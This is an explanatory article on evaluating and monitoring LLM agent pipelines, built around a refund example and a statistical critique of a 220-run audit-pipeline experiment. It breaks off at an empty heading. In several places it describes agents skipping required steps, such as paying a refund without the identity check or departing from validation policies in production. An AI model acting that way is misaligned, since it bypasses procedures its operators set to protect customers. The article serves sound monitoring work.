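# How to evaluate LLM agent pipelines for quality, suitability and efficiency

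## What an agent pipeline is and what there is to measure

An LLM agent pipeline is a program in which one or more large language models (LLMs), together with tools and ordinary code, carry out a task in several steps. Companies use these pipelines to answer customers, check invoices and manage cloud servers. A pipeline is harder to evaluate than a single chatbot answer because it also takes actions, such as reading databases, making payments and sending messages. It can also reach a correct answer through steps its owner would not have allowed.

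### The parts, and a refund pipeline

A language model reads and produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It cannot look anything up by itself. A tool is a function that the model can request by name. For example, the model writes a request to look up an order, ordinary code performs the lookup, and the result is added to the text that the model reads next. The code that builds these prompts, runs the tools and decides whether to call the model again is the harness, sometimes called a scaffold. The survey *Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an LLM-based agent similarly, as control around one or more models for planning, memory, tool use, observation and stopping. Any score therefore reflects the model and the harness together, and a fault can be in code that contains no model.

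An online shop might handle refund requests with a pipeline of five stages, where each stage is a step with its own input and output.

| Stage | Input | Work | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | The customer's message | A model labels the request | "Refund, damaged item" |
| Look up | The message and the label | A model finds the order number and calls the order database | The order record |
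| Check policy | The order record and the shop's policy file | A model calls an identity-check tool, then decides whether to pay and how much | A decision and an amount |
| Refund | The decision and the amount | Ordinary code calls the payment service | A payment confirmation |
| Reply | Everything above | A model writes to the customer | An email |

Suppose a customer writes that the kettle in order 50417 arrived cracked. The order included a $48 kettle and a $12 pack of water filters. The policy file allows a refund for the damaged item only and requires an identity check before any payment. The right outcome is a $48 refund after a successful identity check. One pass through the five stages for this request is called a run.

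### What a trace records

A trace is the ordered record of a run, and most evaluation that goes deeper than reading the final email depends on it. The closest thing to a common format is from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets conventions for recording what software does. It defines a trace as a tree of spans, where each span is the timed record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows a typical tree, with one span for the whole agent and, beneath it, a span for each model call and each tool call. A model-call span records the model's name, the number of input and output tokens, the duration, and why the model stopped, for example because it had finished or requested a tool. OpenTelemetry's list of field names, *Gen AI*, also has fields for the name of the whole workflow (e.g. "customer_support_pipeline") and for an evaluator's score and explanation, so an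 evaluation can be stored with the step it concerns.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* makes messages and system instructions opt-in fields because they may contain personal data. Traces also omit tool arguments and results by default. A default trace of the refund pipeline is enough to count database lookups and check whether the identity-check tool ran. It doesn't include the refund amount or the policy text, so it can't be used to check whether $48 was correct. A shop that wants to grade correctness must either turn on content capture and protect the stored data, or keep the amounts in another log.

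Even token counts and call times can mislead. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, points out that model providers count input tokens differently. Providers can keep a repeated stretch of prompt in a cache and charge less for it. OpenAI's count of prompt tokens includes the cached part, while Anthropic's field for input tokens covers only the uncached part and reports the rest separately. If 9,000 of a prompt's 10,000 tokens come from the cache, OpenAI's field shows 10,000 and Anthropic's shows 1,000, and a chart that copies both makes the second prompt look a tenth as long. OpenTelemetry's convention is to record the full total, so the harness has to add Anthropic's cached and uncached counts together. Holloran also warns that when the code that retries a failed call sits outside the span, a rejected request followed by a success shows up as one fast call.

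These conventions are widely used but unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. On 4 December, Holloran still found everything there marked "Development", which means that field names can change. One apparently has, because the field for tokens written to a cache has a different name in his guide from the one in the older official list. VS Code Copilot nevertheless already emits traces in this form, and Anthropic added trace export to its Claude Platform as a public beta in October, according to *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026). A team that builds monitors on these fields today will probably have to rename some of them.

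### Quality, suitability and efficiency

Once the shop has a trace, it has to decide what counts as a bad run. The workshop paper *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, June 2026) divides this question into three dimensions.

Quality is whether the result is correct, complete and grounded in the sources. If the pipeline refunds $60 for the whole order when only the kettle was broken, it fails on quality, even if its process was careful.

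Suitability is whether the pipeline did the task as instructed, by the required procedure and in a way that fits the context. If it pays the correct $48 but never calls the identity-check tool, it fails on suitability, even if the customer was genuine. The shop requires the check because other customers may not be.

Efficiency measures the tokens, money, time and human review used to produce the result. Suppose the look-up stage fetches the same order record forty times. The refund is correct and the identity check took place, but the customer waited, and the bill grew faster than the number of lookups because each model call processes the results of all earlier lookups again. If the prompt starts at 1,000 tokens and every result adds 500, the forty calls that request those lookups process 430,000 input tokens in total, compared with 1,000 for a single call. Boston and colleagues rightly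 count human correction too, because a pipeline saves the shop very little if a clerk must recheck every refund.

Each of these failures can happen while the other two dimensions are in perfect order, and a single average cannot tell them apart:

| Run | Paid | Identity check | Lookups | Fails on | Average of three pass marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 | Yes | 1 | Quality | 0.67 |
| B | $48 | No | 1 | Suitability | 0.67 |
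| C | $48 | Yes | 40 | Efficiency | 0.67 |

Each run needs a different repair. Run A needs a better reading of the policy, run B needs a gate in front of the payment service, and run C needs a limit on repeated calls.

An average can also rise after a harmful change. Suppose the pipeline scores 0.95 on quality, 0.98 on suitability and 0.60 on efficiency, for a mean of 0.843. An engineer rewrites the prompt of the policy stage to save time, and the model now often leaves out the identity check. Efficiency climbs to 0.90 and suitability drops to 0.70. The mean rises to 0.85, even though close to a third of the runs now break the shop's procedure. Different weights would change this result, but any weighted average lets a gain in one dimension offset a loss in another. A team that needs a single yes or no before a release can set a separate minimum for each dimension.

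Even within one dimension, averaging over many runs hides differences between kinds of task. Boston and colleagues give the example of a system with 87% mean accuracy that is reliable on routine tasks but unpredictable on the complex ones where most of the risk lies. In the shop, 95% accuracy on 900 simple requests and 15% on 100 disputed ones would average 87%.

The dimensions overlap somewhat. If an agent refunds the right sum but mentions another customer's address in its reply, the error fits best under suitability, though it could also count under quality. A wrong refund that a clerk has to reverse is a quality error, but it also takes staff time and so affects efficiency. The dimensions are still worth separating because each needs different evidence. Judging quality requires the correct answer or the source documents, and judging suitability requires the instructions and the order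 of the steps. For efficiency, timings, token counts and a record of staff time are usually enough.

### One run, many runs, or the wiring

Boston and colleagues add a second division, by how much of the system a check has to look at. They call these levels scopes.

Some failures are visible in the run where they happen. The customer wrote 50417, the model called the database with 50471, and the shop refunded another customer's toaster. Anyone with the full trace can find the error by comparing the two numbers. Checking for failures using data from a single run is called within-run monitoring.

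Now suppose the refund fails one time in ten because the payment service is sometimes slow and the harness times out. Each failed run looks like bad luck on its own, and a developer who tries the pipeline five times has a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of seeing no failures. Finding the failure rate requires comparing many runs, which is called cross-run monitoring.

Structural monitoring checks how the stages connect and whether everything that should pass between them does. If a colleague renames the policy file, for example, the harness may give the policy stage an empty text. No error message appears, and the model still makes a plausible and often even correct decision, because its training data included many refund policies. Comparing runs is little help if the file has been missing from the start, since every run lacks it. Listing what each stage should receive, and checking what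 it actually receives against that list, would reveal the gap. In the system on which Boston and colleagues tried their method, a stage meant to cross-check documents similarly received no related documents and reported "pass" every time. In 220 runs of that system, its structural defects hid the errors that the researchers had planted in the data.

A failure's scope is independent of its dimension. For example, an efficiency problem can be confined to one run, such as forty lookups that are visible in that run's trace. If the average rises from one lookup to three after a model update, you can detect the problem only by comparing runs. If the harness sends the customer's entire order history to all five stages, the waste comes from the pipeline's design and occurs equally in every run.

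*Beyond Task Completion* (Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts evaluation by component: the LLM, its memory, its tools and its environment. The scheme followed tests of agents in production at MontyCloud, a cloud-management company. The agents completed their tasks but departed from expected policies or validation steps, and the existing assessments missed it. Under this scheme, a skipped identity check would fall under the LLM (failure to follow instructions) or under tools (wrong sequence of calls). That helps an engineer decide where to start looking, but is less helpful for identifying what kind of harm the shop has suffered. Wang and colleagues separate evidence about the finished product from evidence about the path and the system that produced it, which puts quality on one side and most of suitability and efficiency on the other. Another framework, Procedure-Aware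 Evaluation, has four axes. No experiment has shown that three dimensions and three scopes are the correct number, and Boston and colleagues tested theirs on only one system. The practical reason to use their division is that it separates what went wrong from where one has to look to see it.

### Kinds of monitor, and when they run

A monitor is a check on traces or on the system itself, and each problem it reports is called a finding. Monitors come in three kinds.

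A rule is a fixed condition in code, such as that a refund may not exceed the price paid, or that the agent must call the identity-check tool before any call to the payment service. Rules take little compute and give the same result every time, but they detect only the problems that someone anticipated and wrote a rule for.

A statistical monitor compares a measurement with a reference group, usually by calculating a z-score, which is the distance from the group's mean divided by its standard deviation. If runs average 1.5 lookups with a standard deviation of 0.8, a run with forty has a z-score of about 48. For most measurements, Boston and colleagues flag z-scores above 2, but for timings they use a limit of 3 because a few slow cases are normal. They flag only high values, since an unusually low one rarely indicates inefficiency (though in the refund pipeline it might mean that a step is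 missing). When one run handles a batch of documents, each document can also be compared with the rest of the batch. A statistical monitor finds only what is unusual, so it misses a fault that is present in every case.

No formula can determine whether the reply explains a refusal clearly, or whether the policy stage's reasoning follows from the policy. These questions need a reader, and an LLM judge is a language model used as one. It receives the output or the trace together with written criteria and returns a grade. LLM judges can assess things that rules cannot, but they make mistakes and may grade the same reply differently on another day. Boston and colleagues left them out of their experiment so that any variation in the findings would come from the pipeline and its inputs.

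The timing of a check matters as much as its kind. Before release, the shop can run the pipeline on invented requests with known answers and a dummy payment service. Correctness is easiest to judge at this point, and mistakes lose no money, but the invented requests may not resemble what customers send. During a run, the harness can apply a check between two stages and stop the process if the check fails. Such a check has to be fast, and each false alarm delays a customer with a legitimate claim. After the run, monitors can read the stored traces without slowing anybody down and compare thousands of runs, as Boston and colleagues designed their system to do, but any wrong payment has already been made. For example, a rule that the identity check must come before payment prevents a loss if the harness enforces it during the run, but applying the rule to the traces the next morning can only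 show that the loss occurred.

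## What each monitoring scope can detect in principle

Some faults can't be detected by a monitor, however many runs it processes. A team can work out which ones before collecting any data, mostly by looking at whether the monitor compares cases with each other or checks each case against a stated requirement.

### Why a comparison misses a fault that every case shares

A statistical monitor measures how far each item is from the mean of its reference group. A fault that shifts every item by the same amount shifts the mean by that amount too, so the distance stays the same. Suppose a wiring mistake adds 20 seconds to every run of the refund pipeline from its first day. A run that would have taken 15 seconds takes 35, and the mean rises from 14 to 34. The run is still one second above the mean, the standard deviation hasn't changed, and every z-score is the same as it would have been without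 the fault.

Epidemiologists have the same problem. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, imagined a country where everyone smokes twenty cigarettes a day. Researchers who compared lung cancer patients with healthy people there would find no difference in smoking and would conclude that lung cancer is genetic, because only susceptibility would vary. Rose's remedy was to compare populations with different exposures. Similarly, the shop could send the same requests through a second pipeline, or through a copy with the suspect part repaired.

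The other remedy is to set a requirement that does not come from the data. JMP, a maker of statistics software, explains that manufacturing engineers calculate control limits from the process's own measurements, while specification limits come from the customer or the design. Quality Magazine points out that a process can stay within its control limits and still make unsatisfactory products. In the shop, a rule that every refund must finish within 30 seconds would expose the extra 20 seconds on the first day.

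Detecting a missing step also requires a person or model to state first what should have happened, because a text search finds only what is in the trace. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes LLM agents that look for patterns in large collections of traces, and their instructions include the warning "Search cannot match absence directly". The agents have to imagine what a run with the expected step would contain, search for that, and compare the runs that have it with those that don't. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, concludes more generally that any judgment based on agent logs depends on the reference used to interpret them.

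### The two z-scores

Boston and colleagues make statistical comparisons at two levels. Within a run, the reference group is the set of documents that the run processed:

z = (x − mean) / s

Here x is the measurement for one document, and the mean and standard deviation s cover all the documents in the run, including that one. Across runs, the item is a whole run, and the calculation leaves it out of its own reference group:

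z = (average for this run − mean of the other runs) / (standard deviation of the other runs)

This second form is a leave-one-out z-score. Boston and colleagues use it so that one extreme run cannot inflate the standard deviation and go undetected as a result.

The usual threshold of 2.0 flags about 2.3% of normally distributed values, and timings use a stricter threshold of 3.0. Efficiency monitors flag only high values, and quality monitors flag only low ones, such as unusually low confidence in an extracted field. For symmetrical data, checking one direction instead of both halves the false alarms.

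### A ceiling on the z-score in small groups

The within-run formula includes each document in its own reference group, so it can miss a very slow document when the group is small. Suppose a run processes ten documents, of which nine take 10 seconds and one takes an hour. The mean is 369 seconds and the standard deviation is 1,135, so the slow document has a z-score of (3,600 − 369) / 1,135 = 2.85, and a threshold of 3.0 doesn't flag it. If the document took a week, its z-score would still be 2.85, because the standard deviation would grow in the same proportion as the document's distance from the mean.

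In a group of n items, no z-score can exceed (n − 1)/√n. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, credit this bound to Shiffler (1988) and show where it comes from. If n − 1 items have the same value and the last is larger by ny, the mean is y above the shared value and the last item is (n − 1)y above the mean. The standard deviation is y√n, so the last item's z-score is (n − 1)/√n. Any variation among the other items would increase the standard deviation and lower the score.

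The largest possible z-score is 1.79 in a group of five items, 2.85 in a group of ten and 3.02 in a group of eleven. A threshold of 2.0 therefore needs at least six items, and a threshold of 3.0 needs at least eleven. Boston and colleagues' runs contain about ten documents each. One of their within-run efficiency monitors has a threshold of 3.0, and it produced none of the findings they report. If it compared the ten documents of a run, as their formula prescribes, it could not have produced any, so the lack of findings is not evidence that the timings were normal.

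*Multiple Outliers in Small Samples* (Chamness and Traylor, 2016) reports the ceiling in data from more than 45,000 groups of 14 disks in backup servers. The z-scores for disk activity stopped abruptly at 3.474. That is 13/√14, the highest z-score possible in a group of 14, though the team that supplied the data had suspected a physical constraint.

Leaving the item out of its own reference group removes the ceiling on its score. If the nine ordinary documents take between 8 and 12 seconds, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1.22, the slow document now scores (3,600 − 10) / 1.22, or about 2,900. If all nine took exactly 10 seconds, the formula would divide by zero, so the code needs a minimum value for the standard deviation. Nine documents also give only a rough estimate of the normal spread, which makes false alarms more likely. For normally distributed timings, a leave-one-out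 score based on nine others exceeds 3.0 by chance about 1.1% of the time, compared with 0.13% when the true mean and spread are known. With hundreds of runs in the reference group, the difference is negligible.

Another fix is to keep the ordinary z-score and adjust the threshold to the size of the group. NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers* gives an example with eight measurements of a uranium isotope. Seven lie between 199 and 203, and the eighth is 245.57. Its z-score is 2.47, almost the maximum possible for eight items. The test detects it because the threshold for a group of that size is 2.03.

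### The signal shrinks as a fault spreads

Leaving one item out does not help much when two are faulty. If two of ten documents take an hour, each remains in the other's reference group, and even the leave-one-out score is only 2.67. Chamness and Traylor give the general ceiling for the ordinary z-score when k of n items are outliers of equal size: √((n − 1)(n − k)/(nk)). They prove it for fewer than half the items, but the same algebra works for any number of equal outliers. For ten documents it gives:

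| Slow documents out of ten | Highest possible z-score of a slow document |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.85 |
| 2 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 0.32 |
| 10 | None, because nothing differs |

When two documents are slow, neither can reach even the 2.0 threshold. When nine are slow, the one healthy document is the outlier, with a score of −2.85, but an efficiency monitor does not flag it because it flags only high values. In the disk groups, a third failure would have caused data loss, yet three equally degraded disks could each score at most 1.85.

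More data solves this only if the number of faulty items stays the same while the group grows. If the fault affects a fixed share p of the items, the highest possible z-score approaches √((1 − p)/p). A fault of equal size in each affected run can therefore reach a z-score of at most 3.0 if it affects 10% of runs and 2.0 if it affects 20%, whether the shop compares a hundred runs or a million. If the fault affects every run, the score falls to zero.

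Outlier checks based on the median tolerate more faulty items than checks based on the mean. Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend a modified z-score, 0.6745 × (x − median)/MAD, where MAD is the median distance of the items from their median, and they flag values with scores beyond 3.5. In their example, eight of ten numbers lie between 2.1 and 2.6, and the others are 8.2 and 8.3. The two large numbers have ordinary z-scores of 1.87 and 1.91, but modified scores of about 26. The method fails once more than roughly half the group is faulty, because the median is then itself a faulty value.

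### Scope and test are separate choices

Whatever its scope, a monitor can test by rule or by comparison. It's easy to assume that a check on many runs must be a statistical comparison, or that a check on one run must be a rule, but every combination exists:

| Data | Rule | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One run | The identity check comes before the payment | One document took much longer than the other nine |
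| Many runs | Clerks reverse at most 2% of refunds | This run used far more tokens than the other runs |
| The wiring | The policy stage receives the policy file | The policy stage receives much less text than before the last release |

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2008) formalizes the difference in data. Some requirements apply to each run separately, so checking one run doesn't require data from the others. One of the paper's examples is that a system must not write to the network after reading a file. Other requirements, which the paper calls hyperproperties, apply to a set of runs. A rule with a fixed limit, such as an average response time below one second, can be either kind. Suppose 99 runs average 0.5 seconds per request, one averages 10, and all handle the same number of requests. The system breaks the rule if it applies to each run, but meets it if it applies to all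 runs together, since the overall average is about 0.6 seconds.

Requirements on sets of runs can take a lot of memory and computation to check. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) explains that a monitor judging runs one at a time can usually discard each trace afterwards, whereas one that relates runs to each other must store the earlier traces and recheck the growing set. An average needs only a running total. But if the shop requires that customers with identical claims receive identical refunds, the monitor has to keep every claim and compare each new one with them.

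Boston and colleagues argue that a monitor's scope determines the type of failure it finds. Their choice of monitors cannot establish this, because their cross-run monitors are all statistical and their only structural monitor is a rule, so a difference between the two groups could come from the type of test as easily as from the scope. They also classify one monitor inconsistently. The monitor of how processing time is distributed over the stages is "within" in their list of monitors and "cross-run" in their results.

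### Six kinds of fault

A single bad document in a batch is easiest to detect by checking documents within the run. A rule can catch a mismatch, such as order number 50471 in place of 50417. Comparing documents across the batch can catch a bad one if it has an unusual measurement and the batch is large enough. Run averages make a single bad document harder to detect. For example, one document that takes 60 seconds instead of 10 raises the average of a ten-document run from 10 to 15 seconds. If run averages normally have a standard deviation of 4 seconds, that increase is a z-score of only 1.25.

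Sometimes a whole run is slow, for example because the model provider was overloaded that hour. None of the ten documents then stands out from the batch, but the run stands out from other runs. A time limit would also detect the slowdown from that run alone.

A bad run is harder to detect when its measurements are normal. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, trained classifiers on features of a stock-market assistant's runs, such as token counts, durations and numbers of tool calls. Experts wrote down the expected path for each prompt, and a script marked a run abnormal if it left that path, called any agent or tool more than once, or recorded an error. The best classifier was right on 98% of runs but missed 13 of the 438 abnormal ones in the test set. Another, trained only on normal runs, missed the same 13 and three more.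 The missed runs took wrong but short paths, so their measurements stayed in the normal range. Checking runs directly against the experts' paths would catch these by definition, but someone has to write a path for every prompt, and this assistant had 525 prompts.

An intermittent fault, such as the payment service's occasional timeouts, produces a visible error each time, so a rule can flag each failure within its run. The failure rate takes many runs to establish, and the shop should compare it with a fixed limit. Z-scores for individual runs become useless as failures grow more common, because the ceiling on each failure's score falls. If a quarter of runs time out, each failure scores only about 1.7.

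Detecting gradual drift requires comparing runs over time, and the choice of reference group is critical. Suppose each run uses slightly more tokens than the one before because the harness keeps adding old cases to the prompt. If the increase is steady and there are more than a few earlier runs, the newest run is about 1.7 standard deviations above their mean, however steep the rise. This is because the earlier runs are spread evenly between the starting level and the present one, so the newest lies half their range above the mean, and the standard deviation of an even spread is 0.29 of the range. Token use could therefore triple without crossing a threshold of 2.0. A reference group of recent runs has a similar weakness because it drifts too. The shop needs a fixed baseline, such as the first hundred runs after a release that it has checked.

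Even with a fixed baseline, judging each run separately is a slow way to detect small, lasting shifts. In *NIST/SEMATECH Engineering Statistics Handbook Chapter 6*, Prins describes statistical process control, long used in factories, as comparing what is happening today with what happened previously. The standard Shewhart chart compares each point with limits three standard deviations from the centre and does not accumulate history. The software guide *Memory-based charts* gives the example of a lasting shift of half a standard deviation. After such a shift, each run has a 0.6% chance of crossing the upper limit, so the first alarm takes about 160 runs on average. ASTM, a standards organisation, recommends charts that accumulate history for shifts smaller than 1.5 standard deviations. In one such chart, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), the monitor adds each run's z-score minus 0.25 to a running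 total, resets the total to zero if it turns negative, and raises an alarm when it passes 8. This detects the same shift after about 30 runs, with roughly the same rate of false alarms as the Shewhart chart.

A fault that has been constant since the first run does not show up in any of these comparisons. A structural rule can detect a missing policy file, but not a constant fault that is unrelated to wiring. Suppose the policy file arrives but contains a typo that allows refunds for the whole order. Every input is present and every connection works, but the shop pays $60 instead of $48 each time. To find this fault, the shop needs test requests with known answers or a rule about refund amounts.

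Finally, a fault may occur only with certain inputs, for example if the pipeline misreads dates in requests written in Portuguese. Suppose 5% of requests are in Portuguese, and clerks have to reverse 40% of the refunds for these requests, compared with 2% for all others. The overall reversal rate is 3.9%, which could be mistaken for normal monthly variation. Separating the requests by language makes the fault obvious, but someone has to think of doing so. A test set without Portuguese requests would not reveal the fault.

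| Fault | Within-run monitoring | Cross-run monitoring | Structural monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bad item | Rule, or comparison with the rest of a large enough batch | Weak, because averages dilute it | Only if an input for that item is missing |
| One bad run | Rule; a comparison fails if all items are equally affected | Comparison with other runs, if a measurement is unusual | Only if an input was missing in that run |
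| Intermittent | Rule detects each failure but not the rate | Failure rate against a fixed limit | Only if the wiring causes it |
| Gradual drift | Rule, once a run crosses a fixed limit | Comparison with a fixed baseline, preferably cumulative | Comparison of what stages receive now and received earlier, if that is what drifts |
| Constant since the first run | Rule | Rule, or comparison with a different pipeline | Rule, if the fault is in the wiring |
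| Only with certain inputs | Rule; comparison if the batch contains both kinds of input | Comparison between kinds of input | Rule, if those inputs fail to reach a stage |

### Masking

A constant fault can also hide other faults. Suppose the policy file is missing, and a rule flags every decision that cites no clause of the policy. The rule now flags every run. If the model also refunds $60 instead of $48 in one run, the rule produces the same finding as it does for correct refunds, so the finding gives the shop no information about the amount.

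A stage can also mask errors by failing to report them. The cross-checking stage, for example, received no related documents and reported "pass" whether a document was right or wrong.

In both examples the masking is complete. Boston and colleagues expect this when a structural defect behaves the same way on every run, whatever the content, and measured it in their 220 runs. A defect that depends on the input causes partial masking. Suppose the harness cuts off long messages, which make up 30% of requests, and a monitor that normally catches 90% of errors gives no useful signal on those. If errors are equally common in long and short messages, the monitor catches 63% of all errors. If long messages produce more errors, which seems likely, it catches a smaller share.

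In statistics, "masking" refers to a related effect in which outliers inflate the standard deviation and so hide one another (Chamness and Traylor). If eight documents take 10 seconds, one takes a minute and one takes an hour, the one-minute document has a z-score of −0.28 and appears slightly faster than average. A median or a larger reference group can help with this kind of masking, but neither restores the information lost when a broken stage gives the same output for every case.

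Whether a defect masks an error also depends on where the monitor gets its data. Ordinary code that compares the payment with the damaged item's price in the order database does not use the policy stage's citations, so it catches the $60 refund even while the policy file is missing. Boston and colleagues conclude too broadly that a team must repair structural defects before detecting task errors becomes viable. This holds only for monitors that depend on the broken part's output. A shop can identify those monitors by planting a known error, such as a wrong amount in a test request, and checking whether each monitor's findings change. If they don't, either the defect masks the error or the monitor could never detect it, and repeating the test after the repair will usually show which.

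## A controlled test of the three scopes on 220 runs

Boston and colleagues tested their monitors by planting known errors in the documents that a defective pipeline had to process. They applied monitors of all three scopes to the same 220 runs and attributed the differences in the findings to scope, but their tables better fit the explanation that the results depended on whether a monitor was a rule or a z-score.

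### The pipeline and the planted errors

The pipeline helps with an audit procedure called Subsequent Events and Unrecorded Liabilities. In this procedure, auditors examine what happened after an accounting period ended, partly to find debts that the company should have recorded earlier. Clients' financial records are confidential, so Boston and colleagues used a synthetic data platform called Simthetic to generate records of fictional manufacturing companies. Each bundle holds ten related documents for one company, including invoices, purchase orders, shipping documents and bank statements.

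One hundred of the 120 bundles contain exactly one planted error, which belongs to one of five types: a wrong total, a wrong unit price, a quantity that differs between documents, vendor details that differ between documents, or dates that don't fit the audit period. Each type has four levels of difficulty, from large discrepancies to barely significant ones, with five bundles for each combination of type and level. Separate checking programs confirmed that every planted error was present and that the clean bundles had none. The pipeline processed a clean version for all 120 companies and a version with an error for 100 of them, for a total of 220 runs.

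The researchers knew beforehand that the pipeline had two defects. Its first stage identifies each document's type but doesn't pass the type on, so the extraction stage looks for invoice fields in all ten documents, even a bank statement. The cross-checking stage is also missing its input, so it passes every document. Another stage reported "no findings generated" for every document, so the pipeline itself caught none of the 100 errors. Boston and colleagues chose an immature system because they believe that most agent pipelines enter production before their developers have fully connected the parts. Since the pipeline's verdicts were worthless, the monitors used its traces.

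### What the monitors found

Two of the eight monitors are rules and six are z-scores. The paper names only four of them and identifies the rest by number.

| Monitor | Dimension | Scope | Test | Severity set in advance | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction grounding (DM-095) | Quality | Within-run | Rule | Marginal | 10,057 |
| DM-120 | Quality | Within-run | Z-score | Marginal | 61 |
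| DM-160 | Quality | Within-run | Z-score | Marginal | 18 |
| Extraction completeness (DM-161) | Quality | Cross-run | Z-score | Critical | 23 |
| Stage time concentration (DM-170) | Suitability | Within-run in the list of monitors, cross-run in the results | Z-score | Marginal | 74 |
| Document manifest gap (DM-100) | Suitability | Structural | Rule | Critical | 220 |
| DM-070 | Efficiency | Within-run | Z-score | Marginal | 0 |
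| DM-130 | Efficiency | Within-run | Z-score | Marginal | 0 |

The grounding rule checks whether extracted values have a basis in the source document. It fired on every run because the pipeline was looking for invoice fields in documents that aren't invoices. It produced an average of 45.7 findings per run with a standard deviation of only 1.0, which gives a coefficient of variation (CV, the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.02. Boston and colleagues counted 10,136 within-run findings in total, and this rule produced 99% of them.

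The manifest rule compares the number of documents declared for a run with the number processed. It reported one gap in each of the 220 runs, so its CV was zero. The completeness and stage-time monitors, which the paper reports together as the cross-run group, fired on 41% of runs and produced 97 findings, 23 of them critical, with a CV of 1.25.

Boston and colleagues interpret these figures as a layered diagnosis, in which the within-run monitors detected a constant defect in one stage, the structural monitor detected a gap in the integration, and the cross-run monitors detected the irregular consequences of such gaps. They also propose using the CV to tell the three classes apart when the correct answers are unknown.

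The grounding rule, a within-run rule, found a real defect, and the first run would have been enough to find it. The defect was in the wiring, which never passed the document type to the extraction stage. No monitor checked directly for the other known defect, which was that the cross-checking stage received no documents. A z-score can't detect a count that is zero on every run, and neither rule checked what that stage received.

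The efficiency monitors produced no findings; all 10,453 came from the other six monitors. One efficiency monitor could not have fired on batches of ten, because z-scores can't get high enough in a group that small. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about the efficiency dimension.

### Clean and erroneous documents gave the same findings

Across the 100 companies with both versions, the researchers found that the variation in findings did not distinguish runs with planted errors from clean ones, though they had expected it to. They attribute this to masking: a stage that applies the wrong schema to every document triggers the same findings whether or not the document contains an error.

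The paper gives neither the counts for the two conditions nor a statistical test, but its other figures indicate how strong the evidence is. With 100 runs in each group and a standard deviation of 1.0, chance would typically make the average number of grounding findings differ by about 0.14 between the groups. If every planted error had caused one extra finding, the difference would have been about seven times as large and hard to overlook. The evidence from the rarer monitors is much weaker. DM-160 fired in only nine runs, and each combination of type and difficulty has only five runs with an error.

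A lack of difference can also arise because the monitors were never able to detect these errors. Suppose an invoice for ten parts at $50 each states a total of $600. A perfect extraction stage would copy the $600, which would pass the grounding rule because it appears in the document. The completeness of the extraction and the number of documents would also stay the same. Only a check that multiplies the quantity by the price would catch the error, and none of the four monitors named in the paper does this.

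Masking is more convincing as an explanation of why the pipeline itself missed the errors. The cross-checking stage is supposed to compare quantities and vendors between documents, which it can't do without the other documents. But nobody knows how many of the errors it would have caught with the right input.

Boston and colleagues made no runs with the defects repaired, so although their result is consistent with masking, it doesn't establish masking as the cause. Processing the same 100 pairs again after a repair would distinguish between the two explanations.

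The cross-run findings also lack this comparison. The completeness monitor flagged 23 runs, while normally distributed data would give about five, so extraction was unusually incomplete in some runs. Boston and colleagues attribute this to the wiring defects, but a repaired pipeline might show the same irregularity.

### The CV shows how often a monitor fires

The proposal to recognize a monitor's scope by its CV has a mathematical problem. Suppose a monitor fires at most once per run, and does so in a share p of all runs. The mean number of findings per run is then p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and so:

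CV = √((1 − p)/p)

For a monitor that fires on 41% of runs, this gives a CV of 1.20 whether the monitor reads a single run, compares many or inspects the wiring, so the CV adds no information beyond the firing rate. The paper's figure for the cross-run group is slightly higher (1.25) because a few runs had two findings. If 129 runs had none, 85 had one and six had two, the results match every figure that the paper gives for this group: 97 findings, 41% of runs, a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.55.

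The paper's table of CVs also leaves out two within-run monitors, DM-120 and DM-160. But the paper reports that DM-120 produced 61 findings in 59 runs and DM-160 produced 18 in 9, which is enough to calculate their CVs. The table below includes these CVs and separate values for the two monitors in the cross-run group.

| Monitor | Scope | Test | Runs with a finding | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document manifest gap | Structural | Rule | 100% | 0 |
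| Extraction grounding | Within-run | Rule | 100% | 0.02 |
| Stage time concentration | Disputed | Z-score | about 34% | about 1.4 |
| DM-120 | Within-run | Z-score | 27% | about 1.7 |
| Extraction completeness | Cross-run | Z-score | about 10% | about 2.9 |
| DM-160 | Within-run | Z-score | 4% | about 4.8 |

The values for the stage-time and completeness monitors assume that neither fired more than once per run. The value for DM-160 assumes two findings in each of its nine runs, and any other split would make it higher.

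The CV separates the rules from the z-scores, but it doesn't show whether a monitor is within-run, because within-run monitors have both the second-lowest CV and the highest. Both rules detected a condition that was the same in every run, which gives a CV near zero. A z-score can flag only a minority of any group, so its findings occur in only some runs and its CV is high. A rule for an intermittent fault, such as a timeout in one run in ten, would have a CV of 3 and count as a cross-run monitor by the paper's standard.

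The scope of the stage-time monitor is also doubtful. In any set of values, at most a fifth can lie two or more standard deviations below the mean. If the monitor had compared each run with all the others, as the results section implies, it could have flagged at most about 45 of the 220 runs, or about 56 if it flagged deviations in both directions. It produced 74 findings, and only about six runs had two findings from the group, so the 74 must come from at least 68 different runs. The monitor therefore probably compared documents within a run, as the list of monitors states, unless it tested several stages separately or used some other reference group.

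In that case the cross-run group contains only the completeness monitor, which has 23 findings. The paper presents a mix of 76% marginal and 24% critical findings as characteristic of cross-run monitoring, but the mix comes from combining the completeness monitor, whose findings are always critical, with the stage-time monitor, whose findings are always marginal.

### Triage by severity

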